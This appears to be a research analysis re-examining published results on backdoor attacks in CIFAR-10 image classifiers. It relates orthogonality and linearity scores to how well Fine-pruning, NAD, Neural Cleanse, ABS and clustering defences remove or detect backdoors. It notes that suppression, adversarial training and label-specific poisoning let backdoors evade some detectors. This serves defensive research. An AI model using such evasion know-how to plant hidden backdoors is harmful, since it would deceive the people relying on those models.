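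| Trigger | Score | Fine-pruning, ASR left | NAD, ASR left | Neural Cleanse, index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | orthogonality | −0.58 | −0.81 | +0.70 |
| Patch | linearity | +0.29 | +0.25 | +0.32 |
| Blend | orthogonality | −0.75 | −0.79 | +0.12 |
| Blend | linearity | +0.19 | −0.22 | +0.79 |
| WaNet | orthogonality | −0.66 | −0.79 | +0.17 |
| WaNet | linearity | −0.67 | −0.28 | +0.59 |

These results support the theory much better than the comparison of different attacks did. Across the 13 unmodified attacks on CIFAR-10, the angle correlated weakly with the ASR left by either defence. Within a single trigger, the correlation for NAD was about −0.8 in all three cases. The angle may therefore be useful for comparing versions of one attack, even though it poorly predicts which attacks are hard to remove.

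For Blend and WaNet, each score also predicts the results of a different defence, roughly as expected. Neural Cleanse's index follows linearity and hardly depends on the angle. Neural Cleanse flags 15 of the 18 models with a linearity of at least 0.90, and 5 of the 18 below that. For the patch, the index follows the angle more closely than linearity. Fine-pruning's results for WaNet, however, follow both scores equally well.

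Label-specific poisoning contributes a lot to the correlations for removal, because it produces the smallest angles and most of the largest remaining ASRs. Without it, the correlations weaken to between −0.65 and −0.70 for NAD, and for Fine-pruning to −0.34 with the patch and about −0.6 with the other two triggers.

However, the 18 versions come from six kinds of modification with three settings each, so they are not independent tests. A modification that lowers the angle and separately protects the backdoor would produce the same correlation. Many of the remaining ASRs are also below 4%, where the ranking could easily change if the models were retrained.

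### Models with the same score and different results

Comparing models with matching scores shows how much the defences' results vary for reasons the scores don't capture. Each row below compares two models with the same trigger and angles less than 1° apart, and gives the ASR left after Fine-pruning and after NAD.

| Trigger | First model | ASR left | Second model | ASR left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
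| Patch | low confidence, 66.42° | 13.8 / 17.8 | activation suppression, 65.59° | 2.2 / 6.7 |
| Blend | adversarial training, 62.11° | 15.3 / 6.8 | weight suppression, 61.43° | 2.0 / 2.4 |
| WaNet | label-specific (class 0 to 1), 53.32° | 6.1 / 10.6 | weight suppression, 54.19° | 2.0 / 2.9 |

In each row, the suppressed model is easier to repair. Suppression lowers Blend's angle to 58.63° and WaNet's to 54.19°, well below the 70° that Zhang and colleagues treat as orthogonal, but both removal defences still reduce the ASR to below 4%. The suppressed patch model has low scores on both measures, including a much lower linearity than its partner (0.84 against 0.99), but these did not make its backdoor harder to remove.

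Results can differ just as much within one kind of modification. Of two label-specific patch models, one turns airplanes into automobiles and has an angle of 50.33°, while the other turns cats into frogs and has an angle of 49.36°. Fine-pruning leaves the first with an ASR of 7% and the second with 50%. The cats-to-frogs models also keep the highest ASR for Blend and WaNet, so the choice of classes seems to affect removal in a way that the angle does not reflect. Cats may be harder to classify, which would make it harder for a defence to restore the correct label.

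The same comparison for detection uses pairs whose linearity scores differ by at most 0.01:

| Trigger | First model | Neural Cleanse / ABS | Second model | Neural Cleanse / ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | label-specific (class 7 to 9), 0.87 | 2.58 / 0.99 | activation suppression, 0.88 | 1.47 / 0.75 |
| WaNet | label-specific (class 7 to 9), 0.89 | 2.68 / 1.00 | adversarial training, 0.89 | 1.11 / 0.45 |
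| WaNet | low confidence, 0.91 | 2.51 / 0.93 | weight suppression, 0.91 | 1.44 / 0.60 |

Both detectors flag every model in the first group and miss every model in the second. The differences in ABS's index are more than ten times the gap between equivalent models. Zhang and colleagues made detection somewhat easier for Neural Cleanse on the label-specific models by giving it clean images from the class on which the trigger works.

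Adversarial training directly hinders trigger inversion, which relies on imperfect versions of the trigger having some effect. If a network has been trained not to respond to noisy triggers, the search has less to guide it, however linear the network's response to the real trigger. This could explain why both detectors miss all three WaNet models with adversarial training, while NAD still reduces their ASR to below 2%.

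### Finding the poisoned images

Zhang and colleagues also tested input detection on one WaNet model from each variation. They do not give the settings, but the published accuracy and ASR match those of models in the other experiments, so the scores can be looked up. The last two columns give the share of poisoned images detected.

| Variation | Orthogonality | Linearity | Neural Cleanse | Activation Clustering | Spectral Signatures |
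|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% poisoned | 63.54° | 0.93 | 2.84 | 100% | 100% |
| Low confidence | 67.40° | 0.91 | 2.51 | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | 61.34° | 0.84 | 1.30 | 100% | 100% |
| Label-specific | 50.47° | 0.89 | 2.68 | 0% | 30% |
| Activation suppression | 63.97° | 0.85 | 1.55 | 0% | 40% |
| Weight suppression | 65.89° | 0.91 | 1.44 | 0% | 20% |

Activation Clustering finds every poisoned image under three variations and none under the other three. Linearity does not explain the difference. The models where it succeeds have linearity scores of 0.93, 0.91 and 0.84, the lowest of the six, and the models where it fails have scores of 0.89, 0.85 and 0.91. The angle does not explain the difference either, except that the label-specific model has the smallest angle and is among the failures.

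Latent separation is a better explanation. In plots of the internal representations, poisoned and clean images overlap heavily in the three models where clustering fails. Activation suppression would tend to produce this overlap directly, since it pulls the network's activations towards those of a clean model. The paper presents these results as support for its hypotheses about adversarial training and suppression, but both methods still found every poisoned image when adversarial training was used.

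Different kinds of detector also miss different models. Neural Cleanse flags the label-specific model but misses the adversarially trained one, while Activation Clustering finds nothing in the label-specific model and everything in the adversarially trained one. A single property of the backdoor is unlikely to explain both results.

The test of Spectral Signatures was probably very small, as in the main comparison. The published rates are consistent with a test of only 10 poisoned images, in which case the difference between 20% and 40% is two images.

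### Gaps in the evidence

The published tables report one training run per setting and give no ranges. The 14° gap between the two equivalent WaNet models suggests a standard deviation of about 10°, although two models give only a rough estimate. Averaging ten runs would reduce the uncertainty to about 3°, enough to measure the 12° drop in the low-confidence patch model fairly reliably.

The adversarial training and suppression experiments also lack their own unmodified models, so their results can only be compared with unmodified models from other experiments. Every model with activation suppression has a clean accuracy of about 95%, compared with about 94% for the unmodified models, so their training may have differed in other ways as well. The results may also contain a copying error, because the patch and Blend models with the middle setting of weight suppression have identical clean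 accuracy after Fine-pruning, and identical clean accuracy and ASR after NAD, all to two decimal places.

None of the variations changes only one score for every trigger. Low confidence nearly does this for the patch, but it also lowers Blend's linearity from 0.97 to 0.93 and WaNet's from 0.94 to 0.91. Adding the cosine between the clean and backdoor gradients to the training loss would be more direct, since the attacker could then set the angle while holding linearity and confidence fixed.

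Experiments that raise the scores would also help. The variations mostly make an easy backdoor harder to stop, and there are many ways to do that. If the angle of Reflection or Composite were raised without changing the trigger, and Fine-pruning then began to work, the evidence that orthogonality is the cause would be much stronger.

Later work has cited the scores more than it has tested them in this way. Peinemann and colleagues mention both properties as earlier findings that give no bounds on attack success. Zhu and colleagues use low orthogonality to explain why defences fail against Reflection, SIG and Narcissus, but they compare different attacks, so other differences between the attacks could also explain the failures. They also wrongly state that BTI-DBF leaves Narcissus with an ASR of 81%. In their own table, that figure is for Neural Cleanse, and BTI-DBF reduces the ASR to 1.4%.

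BI-BAU, the defence that Zhu and colleagues propose, has a setting that directly controls an angle. It determines how far the altered images may move along the features of clean images, and its highest value favours a right angle. Changing this setting on a single backdoored model would keep the attack fixed. But it would change the direction of the unlearning, not the angle between the backdoor and the clean task, so it could not show whether the backdoor's own angle matters.

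Abad and colleagues still list theory connecting defences to the characteristics of attacks as future work. They also found that only about 58% of defence papers test against an attacker who adapts to the defence. The six variations are useful for such tests regardless of what the scores mean, because an attacker who controls training can suppress activations or lower confidence without measuring either score.
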